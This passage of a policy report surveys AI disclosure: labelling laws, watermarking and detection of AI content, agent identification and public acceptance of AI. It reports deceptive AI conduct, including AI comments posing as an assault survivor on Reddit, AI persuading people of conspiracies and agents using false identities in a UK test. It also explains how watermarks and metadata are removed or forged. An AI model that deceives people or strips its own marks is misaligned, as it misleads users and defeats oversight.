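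In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators objected that nobody visits the forum to debate with software or "to be experimented upon". That objection would stand even if the bots had persuaded no one, because users would still have spent time replying to AI-generated comments written as if by a rape survivor.

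A set of experiments that was arguably riskier caused no such outcry. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had AI argue for conspiracy theories. Participants agreed to take part, the researchers did not hide that they would be talking to AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy then got a correction. Participants' consent made the experiment acceptable, but as the title indicates, the AI could still persuade people who had been told about the AI and warned of inaccuracies.

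Asking each user for consent might not have been enough on Reddit. The forum had a rule against undisclosed bots that protected the discussion as a whole, and one member could not waive it for the others. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, suggests that researchers may need to consult the community as well as individuals.

An AI label on the invented assault survivor's comment would have taken away the reason to believe it, because a claim to have lived through an assault is worthless as evidence if a machine makes it. A statistic, by contrast, is as true from a machine as from a person. Gallegos and colleagues' policy arguments contained no personal testimony, so their finding about labels can't be extended to it.

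### Protection and the right to know

Disclosure laws have two possible justifications. One is that the notice protects people by changing what they do. The other is that people have a right to know what they are dealing with, whether or not they would act differently. For example, a patient may want to know that a trainee will perform her operation even if trainees' results are just as good and she would go ahead anyway.

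The experiments on persuasion weaken the first justification for notices that reveal only that something is AI. Supporters of bans are right that such a notice does little for people who stay in the conversation. Evidence from sales calls suggests that it is better at letting people leave, and one of two experiments found that a notice revealing the purpose can help people resist. These experiments did not test a ban, so they do not show that one would protect people better.

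The same results hardly weaken the second justification, that people have a right to know, because this right does not depend on what they do with the knowledge. The relevant evidence is whether people are missing the information and object to that. Reddit's users did not know they were dealing with AI, and they minded a great deal. About two thirds of the news readers in Prajod and colleagues' experiment preferred a detailed notice about AI, although it lowered their trust. Almost everyone who talked to the campaign chatbot already knew it was AI, so a label did little to serve their right to know.

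A right to know supports a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks. It does not require reminding a widower every three hours that he is talking to an AI if he has never doubted it. Repeated reminders can only be justified if they protect people, and the evidence is weakest for that claim.

People's right to know may also extend to who wants to persuade them and of what, which Article 50(1) does not require a chatbot to reveal. People often resent the purpose of hidden influence more than the use of a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor but does not cover chatbots.

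Extending that rule would also have a drawback, because a health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to disclose its aim and would probably persuade fewer people. Someone who cares only about results might exempt the service, while someone who believes in a right to know would accept the loss, because the people it no longer persuades are those who would have objected if they had known its aim.

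## Whether AI-made content and AI agents can be reliably identified

A rule that people must label AI-made content works only if someone can spot the content that isn't labeled. Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants in 2024 and found that people told deepfakes from genuine images, voices, videos and text 55.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Practice helps, at least with text. In 2025 Russell and colleagues asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Few readers have that much practice, so lawmakers have turned to software.

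### How software identifies AI-made content

The first method is *signed metadata*. An image generator can save a record with each image of which tool made it and when. The provider's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if anything in the image changes, and signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the provider's public key to check that the provider signed this record for this image. C2PA, an industry standard, works this way.

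A valid signature is strong evidence of who signed the record, because forging one requires the secret key, but a dishonest signer can sign a false record. The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many apps delete metadata from uploads. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real.

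A *watermark* is part of the content itself, so a screenshot usually preserves it. In an image, it consists of small changes to many pixels that people can't see but a detector can. In text, the provider has to hide the pattern in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one way of doing this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several plausible options. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a person who knows nothing of the lists will use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. The detector measures how far the actual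 count G exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green and 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7, and a person would produce such a text by chance less than once in 100 million times. If 35 of 50 tokens are green, the share is the same but z is only 2.8, and about one in 300 human texts of that length would score as high. A platform that flagged posts at that score would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every million human posts of that length.

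Rewriting or translating a watermarked text replaces its tokens and weakens the watermark. The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of dates. Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can survive an attacker who keeps altering the content while checking that its quality holds up. People can also forge watermarks, for example to make a genuine photograph of a politician look AI-generated.

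Without marking the content itself, providers can also keep *logs* of what their systems produce, or *fingerprints*, which are compact summaries that still match after small changes. Krishna and colleagues (2023) stored 15 million AI-written texts and searched them for close matches in meaning. They detected 80% to 97% of AI-written texts that another program had paraphrased, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts. A match shows that the provider's system produced something very similar. But each provider can search only its own records, and a complete log contains everything its customers asked it to write.

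*Classifiers* estimate from the content alone whether AI made it, so they need no cooperation from the provider, but their error rates vary widely. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in July 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. The best detectors have improved greatly since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one, and the best commercial one, Pangram, almost never missed AI text or wrongly flagged human text. But its makers have to keep up with new models, so a result from 2025 may not hold for the models of 2026.

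Detectors for AI-made images, sound and video do worse outside the laboratory. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025), leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024 than on earlier tests.

Even a small error rate matters when most people are honest. Suppose AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays at a school, and a detector flags 90 of those and 2% of the others. It would wrongly flag 18 essays, one in six of all those it flags. A detector's result can justify a conversation with a pupil, but it is weak grounds for punishment without other evidence.

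### Marks by providers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make the output detectable as AI-made. The duty applies to narrow tools such as voice cloners as well as to general-purpose chatbots. DLA Piper explains the four tests that a provider's marking has to pass:

- It is effective if it enables people to distinguish AI-made content.
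- It is reliable if it works accurately across the kinds of content the system produces.
- It is robust if it survives both common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- It is interoperable if other systems can detect the mark, whichever provider added it.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded that no single technique currently meets all four criteria, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Signed metadata is precise but easily lost, while a watermark lasts longer but often needs a detector from the provider that added it.

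Some outputs need no mark, including source code, single words, and messages between machines that nobody reads. Standard editing is also exempt. Covington (2026), another law firm, reported that the Commission's May draft treated translation as a substantive change that required a mark, but the final guidelines count it as standard editing. If the broadband company uses AI to translate a letter into Polish, the translation doesn't need a mark, but an AI summary of the letter does.

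Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply, while providers of later systems must mark their output from launch. Images, sound and video made before 2 August don't need marks. A provider can't avoid the duty merely because marking is expensive, though Faegre Drinker notes that a regulator may consider cost when assessing what is proportionate.

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by the start of December 2026. That is unsurprising, because until then the marking duty applied only to systems launched in the previous four months, and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules when one company makes both a chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it, so the AI Office, rather than a national regulator, may bring the first case involving a major chatbot.

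### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet the marking and labelling duties. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, around half of them small or recently founded. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

Providers that sign must generally use at least two techniques, such as signed metadata and a watermark. According to Paul, Weiss, one technique is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and for systems built into physical products that keep the output inside the product. Text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark, which fits the arithmetic above. Most chatbot replies to a billing question and most social media posts are shorter than that, though the threshold may fall as the techniques improve.

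Signatories must also prohibit their users from stripping metadata. A provider can write that into its terms of service, but it can't stop people from taking screenshots or uploading files to an app that deletes metadata automatically.

The Code requires providers to offer a detection tool, normally free of charge, which goes further than the text of Article 50(2). Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use if detection costs them a lot, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always have free access. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, someone who suspects a video is AI-made may have to try one company's tool after another. According to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google has already shared its SynthID watermark with OpenAI,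 Apple, Nvidia and others.

Forensic detection, which identifies AI-made content after someone has removed its marks, remains optional because the available tools don't yet meet the Act's quality requirements. A provider can therefore comply fully with the Code and still be unable to identify its own output once a determined user has removed the marks.

According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Signing doesn't prove that a company has complied, and regulators can still examine what signatories do. Companies that don't sign will probably have to compare their own measures with the Code's and answer more requests for information.

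DLA Piper cautions that a mark shows only that AI made or altered the content, not whether the content is accurate, lawful or original. A missing mark doesn't prove that a person made the content, since the content may be old or exempt, or its mark may have been removed.

### Labels by deployers

The hidden mark doesn't replace a label that people can see. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that an image, recording or video is a deep fake. A deep fake must resemble a person, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could, and falsely appear authentic, whatever the deployer intended. In the Commission's examples, an AI-made video of a chief executive congratulating employees is a deep fake, but one of mice arguing in human language about cheese isn't. The broadband company's presenter could count even though she resembles nobody in particular, because such a woman could exist.

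Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a discreet disclosure, for example in the end credits. Most advertising doesn't qualify for this lighter rule. Under the Code, a label must be recognisable without a click and stay visible for long enough. The Commission has designed three icons that deployers may use. Audio-only content needs a spoken disclaimer.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include politics, public health and consumer safety. This rule covers the town newspaper that uses AI to write up council meetings, but the newspaper can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have the competence, information and time to judge the substance, and the authority to reject it, so correcting the spelling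 is not enough. The review must also come after any AI editing, so the newspaper loses the exception if it uses AI again to shorten the approved article.

The exception gives newspapers a reason to employ editors, which may help readers more than a label would. But it also means that when an article has no label, a reader can't tell whether a reporter wrote it, an editor checked an AI draft, or the newspaper broke the law. Signatories to the Code must keep records of their workflows for a regulator to inspect, but readers have no right to see them.

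Article 50 has two further gaps on deep fakes. First, a person who uses AI privately is not a deployer, so Article 50(4) does not require a teenager to label a fake video of a classmate that she makes for fun. Other laws may still forbid the video, and the provider of the video generator must still mark it. Second, platforms that only spread other people's content are not deployers either, and Article 50 imposes no duty on them, even though their apps often strip the metadata. The Commission encourages them to preserve the marks, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks from deceptive content.

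### California and China

California's SB 1000, which amended the state's AI Transparency Act, took effect when Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), the Act no longer applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers of generative AI available to the public in California must now put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as is technically feasible. The disclosure must record the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier for the item, and whether AI created or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free public tool that reads these disclosures, and the tool may not reveal anyone's personal data without their informed consent.

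California's SB 1000 doesn't cover text, while Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act does. Text is the hardest kind of content to identify, but it is also most of what the broadband customer will receive. SB 1000 is stricter in one respect, because it legally requires a free verification tool, which in the EU comes only from a voluntary code.

From 1 January 2027, SB 1050 will require an advertisement published in California that prominently features a synthetic performer to disclose this near the performer, for long enough that a reasonable consumer will notice. A synthetic performer is a figure or voice that appears human but doesn't depict an identifiable person. The law would apply if the broadband company's invented presenter advertised a new package, but probably not if she explained a customer's bill. The EU's deep fake rule can cover both uses.

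China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, place more of the work on platforms. AI services must add visible labels to text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and put a hidden label with the provider's name or code in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't but the user declares that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

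These graded labels show how strong the evidence is, unlike a simple "AI" label. The system would also have flagged the video that *The Washington Post* uploaded, provided the platforms checked it before stripping the metadata. However, the "suspected" category relies on classifiers, which make errors, and a user whose own photograph gets this label has to persuade the platform that she took it. Requiring platforms to check the origin of every post also gives them a capability that a government can use for other purposes. A user can get content without a visible label by asking the AI service for it, but the service must explain her responsibilities and keep a log for at least six months.

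### Amazon against Perplexity

The same question applies to actions taken by AI agents. A website normally identifies a visitor's software by its *user-agent string*, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to name itself. Nothing verifies this line, so an agent can identify itself honestly, not mention that it is an agent, or imitate an ordinary browser.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*.

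Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A district court granted an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. The appeals court reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed the store, with the agent's help. The judges also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminally liable, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. They limited the decision to the facts before them, and in September the court let it stand.

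Amazon then relied more on its contract with its customers. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's assistant Muse and told users in a pop-up that an unauthorised AI agent had violated its conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon evidently had another way of recognising Muse, since it managed to block it.

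The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its servers behave. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court's ruling on hacking law does not decide whether an agent must identify itself to a website.

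Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act doesn't require machines to notify each other, so a shopping agent that only loads pages and fills in forms may have to notify only its own user.

Amazon and Perplexity both have a commercial interest in whether shopping agents must identify themselves. Amazon compares these agents to delivery apps, which it says have to respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. Perplexity argued that Amazon dislikes agents because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Shops can immediately turn away agents that identify themselves, so operators have good reason not to disclose them. A duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if it also limited the grounds on which a dominant shop could refuse them.

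### Identifiers for agents

In a 2026 UK government test, AI agents used false identities, so a rule requiring agents to identify themselves needs identifiers that they can't make up. Researchers have proposed several, and in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running copy of a system an identifier that links to information about it, such as who is responsible for it and whether it has caused incidents.

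A narrower proposal, Web Bot Auth, replaces the unverified user-agent string with a signature. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. A website can then verify that the request came from that company's agent. OpenAI already signs its ChatGPT agent's requests. The signature doesn't show which user the agent is acting for or whether that user authorised a purchase. South and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a credential that the user issues to the agent, stating what it may do on the user's behalf.

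With both in place, the roofer who received Anna Keller's enquiry could confirm that a known company's agent wrote to him and that she had instructed it. The EU's digital identity wallets, which member states must offer by the end of 2026, could hold her side of the proof. But nothing would force a fraudster to use the system. A missing signature would be suspicious only once most honest agents had one, just as an unsigned letter from a bank is suspicious because banks normally sign their letters.

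These identifiers would reduce users' privacy. Shops already track customers, but if an agent showed the same credential to every shop, clinic and council office, those organisations could link all of its errands to one person. The operator could limit this by giving websites a different pseudonym each time and releasing the principal's name only under a court order. The roofer would then know that somebody was accountable for the enquiry without learning who, which may be enough for a quote but not for a contract.

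### Credentials that prove someone is human

Since software can't reliably tell which accounts are AI, another approach is to let people prove that they are human. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer give each person at most one credential, which the person could use on several websites without being traced from one to another.

A government office might issue someone the credential after checking her passport, without learning where she uses it. When she joins a forum, her phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also generates a pseudonym that is always the same for that forum and different everywhere else. If the forum bans her, she can't come back under a new name, but the forum and a shop can't tell from her pseudonyms that they are dealing with the same person.

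On r/ChangeMyView, such a credential would have made the Zurich researchers' experiment harder, because each of them could have opened only one account. It would not have stopped them from pasting AI-written comments into those accounts, since it proves only that a person holds the account and not that she wrote what is posted there. People could also sell or lend their credentials.

The initial check intrudes on privacy the most, because an issuer can't limit each person to one credential without a way of telling people apart. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises to do this. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in the country, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Using passports avoids the iris scan but excludes people who don't have a passport. If many websites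 demanded a credential, an issuer could shut someone out of much of public life by refusing to give them one, so Adler and colleagues wanted people to be able to choose among several issuers.

### Which duties outsiders can check

Regulators, journalists and customers can check some duties without a company's cooperation, but they have to take compliance with others largely on trust.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
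|---|---|---|
| Provider marks its output | Generate samples, alter them as ordinary users would, and run the detection tool | Output of systems whose providers ignore the law |
| Chatbot discloses that it is AI | Open a chat and ask | Very little |
| Deployer labels a deep fake | Look for files that carry a hidden mark but no visible label | Deep fakes without a surviving mark |
| Publisher labels public-interest text | Little, beyond what a classifier suggests | Whether an editor really reviewed the text |
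| Agent discloses that it is AI | Give the agent an errand that leads it to a tester | Whether software sent any particular message |
| Agent names its principal | Little, unless it carries a verifiable credential | Whether the named person sent it |
| Worker or student discloses AI use | Little, unless the work contains a telling mistake | Most use |

Outsiders can mainly test whether providers meet their duties, because a provider's product behaves much the same for testers as for everyone else. A deployer's or author's duty applies to a single video, article or email, and the evidence usually stays with the person who made it. Regulators can make these duties easier to check by asking for records, such as the records of editorial workflows described in the Code.

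Enforcement based on marks in files can catch a newspaper that uses a compliant generator and forgets a label, but not a forger who uses an unmarked model. Early cases under Article 50(4) are therefore likely to involve carelessness by companies more often than the deliberate deception that worried the law's supporters.

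## Where people draw the line between acceptable and creepy uses, and whether it moves

People who know that a system is AI still have to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a man on a train wears camera glasses that match the faces around him to photographs on the internet and show him each passenger's name and employer. Most passengers would probably call this creepy. In 2024 two Harvard students built something close to it from ordinary camera glasses, a face search engine and a language model, and published a video of themselves approaching strangers with the information it had found.

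The argument about bans depends partly on how much weight to give people's sense that a use is creepy. If that feeling fades as they get used to a technology, a ban may outlaw something they would soon have accepted. But if the feeling is a response to real harm, waiting for it to fade means waiting until people no longer notice the harm.

### Three accounts of creepiness

*A Theory of Creepy*, by Tene and Polonetsky, attributes creepiness to technology that develops faster than shared norms. Its abstract, quoted in Language Log's *COVID-1984*, uses "creepy" for situations where social values and technological capabilities do not line up. People used to know that they shouldn't peer through a neighbour's open window or hire a detective to investigate a casual date. Now that records are easy to search, it may seem responsible to check the driving record of the nanny who takes the children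 to school, but people have no shared norm about checking the other parents in the car pool or a date who offers a lift.

Such a gap can close if people come to accept the new capability or if they agree that nobody should use it. Tene and Polonetsky don't predict which will happen, and they warn that feelings of creepiness are subjective and hard to generalise.

McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) studied what makes people, rather than machines, seem creepy. They surveyed 1,341 people, mostly in the United States and only 312 of them men. Participants rated how likely a creepy person was to show each of 44 behaviours, such as avoiding eye contact, according to Jarrett (2016). Unusual body language and unpredictability predicted creepiness. They concluded that creepiness is "anxiety aroused by the ambiguity of whether there is something to fear ...", as quoted in Knox College's *International Media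 Take a Close Look at Knox Research* (2016). The broadcaster KQED illustrates the idea with a killer on the loose, who is frightening but not creepy because the danger is clear, and an awkward cousin, who is strange but harmless.

The passengers on the train can't tell whether the man is looking them up, or why, so on this account his glasses are creepy. They would stop being creepy if the passengers learned that he was harmless, but also if they learned that he was stalking one of them, because they would then be afraid rather than unsure. A technology can therefore become less creepy without becoming safer.

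In *Creepy Technology*, Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues (2021) developed a questionnaire for measuring how creepy a device seems. It covers whether the device seems to have malice behind it, whether people would want it and whether they can predict what it will do. Only the last of these closely matches McAndrew and Koehnke's idea, so people seem to use "creepy" for more than one objection.

In her 2004 theory of *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that every setting has norms about what information belongs there and who may pass it to whom. Whether someone breaks those norms doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. For example, when a patient tells her doctor about a miscarriage, the doctor may tell a specialist. But if the clinic tells her employer, it breaks the norms under which she spoke, even if the employer does nothing with the information.

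Nissenbaum's theory also explains why people can object to the glasses even though the passengers' faces were already public. Strangers on a train can see a passenger's face, but by custom they don't learn her name from it. The glasses use a photograph she posted for her friends to identify her to those strangers. Nissenbaum doesn't think breaking a norm is always wrong, since a new flow of information may serve the purposes of a setting better than the old one. But somebody has to decide what those purposes are, and people who disagree about the glasses are likely to disagree about that too.

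### A hundred uses of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans for *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, choosing the sample to match the population by sex, age and political affiliation. The survey covered 40 personal uses of AI, 40 uses by organisations and 20 ways of treating AI systems. Each participant rated 12 of these 100 items, so each item received about 70 ratings.

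Participants first ticked whether an entry was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average ratings ranged across most of the scale.

| Entry | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 |
| Drafting emails and summarising meetings | 5.88 |
| Handling customer service requests without a person | 5.12 |
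| Monitoring public spaces for possible crime | 4.35 |
| Giving emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 |
| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 |
| Monitoring public spaces for breaches of social norms | 3.42 |
| Making hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 |
| Having a romance with a voice or text system | 2.11 |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |
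| Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons | 1.31 |

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the five qualities explained these averages by predicting each entry's rating from a model fitted to the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average ratings across the entries, but only 69.6% when the model included just risk and benefit. Dishonesty and unnaturalness therefore matter too. For example, only 19% of raters thought using AI to make a dating profile more attractive was risky, and 48% thought it was beneficial, but 84% thought it was dishonest, and its average rating was 3.23.

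For personal uses, the best-fitting formula was:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

The formula measures each quality as the share of raters who ticked it. For an AI assistant that helps people with cognitive disabilities, 83% ticked benefit, 36% ticked risk, and few ticked the others. The formula predicts a rating of about 5.6, and the actual rating was 5.62. Reduced accountability has little effect here, but it significantly lowered acceptance of uses by organisations. People seem to care less about who is accountable for a friend's AI-written party invitations than for a refused benefit claim.

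The two kinds of monitoring in the table show how much purpose matters. Cameras could do both, and raters thought the two uses were about equally risky (45% and 47%). But 72% saw a benefit in looking for crime and only 35% in looking for breaches of social norms, and the ratings for the two uses were nearly a point apart.

The 91.4% may partly reflect how the survey worked, since people who dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list because they dislike it. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by averaging the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, weighting the two groups equally. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance, which is still a lot but just under the 50% target the researchers had set in advance. The model also predicts average ratings, not individual ones. Only 36.7% of the variation in single ratings came from differences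 between the entries, so two passengers on the same train may well disagree about the glasses.

### What a one-time survey can't show

People who had used AI more were more accepting of it. The correlation between overall experience and acceptance was 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation in acceptance between people. Experience with a particular use predicted acceptance of that use somewhat better, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses. The pattern was stronger still when comparing uses instead of people, and the uses people knew best were mostly ones they accepted. Raters had the most experience with AI customer service that involved no person, and they rated it well above neutral.

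Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses of AI spread and then become more acceptable as people get used to them. But they questioned everyone only once, so people may use AI because they already approved of it. The comparison between engineers who had adopted AI and those who had not has the same weakness. Companies also tend to launch what they expect customers to tolerate, which would make common uses popular from the start.

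The results for organisations count slightly against this explanation. People don't usually choose whether a company answers them with a chatbot, yet experience was still associated with acceptance, though more weakly (0.21). Choice could still play a part, since a customer who hates chatbots may phone instead and gain less experience of them.

Asking similar groups the same question over several years gives better evidence of change, and the Pew Research Center has done this with a broad question about AI in daily life. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while chatbot use grew enormously. This makes it hard to believe that familiarity alone brings approval, though it doesn't refute the feedback loop, because people may grow fonder of their own email assistant while worrying more about AI in general.

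Eriksson and colleagues call their results a snapshot and say new moral concerns may emerge as AI becomes more capable. All their participants were American, and people elsewhere may weigh the five qualities differently.

### Objections that better AI would answer, and those it wouldn't

Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said in 2010 that the company's policy was to go right up to the "creepy line" without crossing it. He put brain implants beyond the line, at least until the technology got better. This is an *objection about performance*, which a better implant would resolve. Someone who thinks no company should put anything in a customer's brain has an *objection of principle*, which would remain however good the implant became.

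Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate objections to how well AI does a job from objections in principle to using it for that job. They asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating a sample of ten. Participants judged whether AI should take over an occupation given what it can do today, and then again while imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. They also answered questions designed to measure *moral repugnance*, the sense that using AI for a job is wrong in itself whatever the benefits.

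Participants supported automating 30% of occupations (about 280) with current AI and 58% (about 545) with better, cheaper AI. People who changed their minds evidently had objections about performance. For 12% of occupations (about 113), participants found automation morally repugnant even if the AI improved. On a scale from 1 to 7, repugnance was highest for clergy (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). It was lowest for file clerks (2.17). Funeral directors and artists were also among the occupations participants considered off-limits, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article reposted by SUFE, a Shanghai university.

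For roughly 30% of occupations, including bakers and nuclear reactor operators, people did not support automation even by superior AI but did not find it repugnant either. Support for AI that helps people with their work was 94% with current AI and barely rose when the AI improved, because it was already so high.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* finds that people's acceptance of AI doesn't always match what it can do. People would already accept AI cashiers and conveyor operators, though AI can't yet fully do those jobs. They resist AI school psychologists and fraud examiners even where AI is capable of the work. The resistance to AI fraud examiners seems at odds with Eriksson and colleagues' results, in which detecting financial fraud was among the most accepted uses of AI (5.60). The most likely explanation is that people welcome a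 tool that flags suspicious payments but don't want AI to replace the person who decides whether somebody is a fraudster.

Three features of the survey limit what we can infer from it about the future. About 25 people rated each occupation, so the exact order of neighbouring occupations means little. The 12% is a share of occupations, not workers, and a country has far more childcare workers than administrative law judges. Participants answered the second question straight after the first, with only the quality and price of the AI changed, which may have prompted some to change their answer. Riley expects that people may be less comfortable once automation is actually happening, when they have more at stake than in a thought experiment. Participants were not asked whether they would accept automation in their own jobs.

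An objection of principle may not be permanent either. Friis and Riley showed that such objections held when people were asked, in one sitting, to imagine that AI had improved. Nobody has followed the same people for twenty years to see whether their views change. Some participants may also not have accepted the premise. A parent who says that a robot must never look after a toddler may doubt that any robot could do it better, even when asked to imagine one that could.

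Friis and Riley point out that the occupations people protect from AI pay more on average and employ disproportionately many white workers and women. If public resistance decides which jobs survive, it will often protect workers who already earn more.

### The glasses under each test

One train passenger might object to glasses that identify strangers because they could mistake her for a wanted criminal, which is an objection about performance. Another might object in principle to a stranger learning her name. More accurate glasses would satisfy the first passenger but make things worse for the second, because they would reveal her name more often.

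Eriksson and colleagues' list didn't include such glasses, but their formula for personal uses gives a rough idea of how acceptable people would find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people thought them risky, 50% beneficial to someone, 40% dishonest, 30% unnatural and 30% a way of avoiding accountability. The formula gives 3.6, a little below neutral. Now suppose that a woman who can't recognise faces wears glasses with almost the same hardware, but hers name only colleagues who have agreed to it. If 40% thought this risky, 80% beneficial, 10% dishonest, 20% unnatural and 10% a way of avoiding accountability, the score would be 5.2.

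Raters ticked the benefit box if a use helped anyone, so the man's convenience would count in favour of his glasses even though the passengers gained nothing. Under Nissenbaum's theory, his convenience wouldn't justify taking the passengers' names out of the setting where they had given them. His use is therefore more clearly unacceptable under her theory than under the survey formula, while the woman's is acceptable because her colleagues agreed.

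The tests also respond differently when the glasses or their surroundings change.

| Change | Norms lagging behind technology | Uncertain threat | Contextual integrity | Five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses stop confusing similar faces | No clearer what is allowed | Little change | Worse, because more names reach strangers | More acceptable, because less risky |
| A light comes on whenever the wearer looks someone up | Less creepy if people agree on what to do when they see it | Less creepy, though perhaps more alarming | No change, because the name still gets out | More acceptable, because less dishonest |
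| Half the carriage wears them | Less creepy if people settle on a rule | Less creepy, because a wearer no longer stands out | Depends on whether strangers on trains are better off without anonymity | More acceptable if experience changes minds |

A manufacturer could improve the glasses' results on three of the four tests by adding the light, but this would not protect anyone's name. A disclosure rule has the same weakness here. A passenger who sees the light learns that the man is looking her up, but by then he has her name and she can only move to another carriage.

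The AI Act regulates how facial images are collected, not the glasses. Article 5 bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately gathering facial images from the internet or security cameras. This ban fits contextual integrity better than creepiness, because most people never see such a database, so it can't unsettle them.

### Discomfort that people live with

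A 2012 Slate article listed things that people were then calling creepy, including holograms of dead singers, advertisements based on browsing habits, software that predicted where people would go next, and cameras in bars that counted the men and women inside. Facebook had just withdrawn a feature for finding friends nearby after an uproar.

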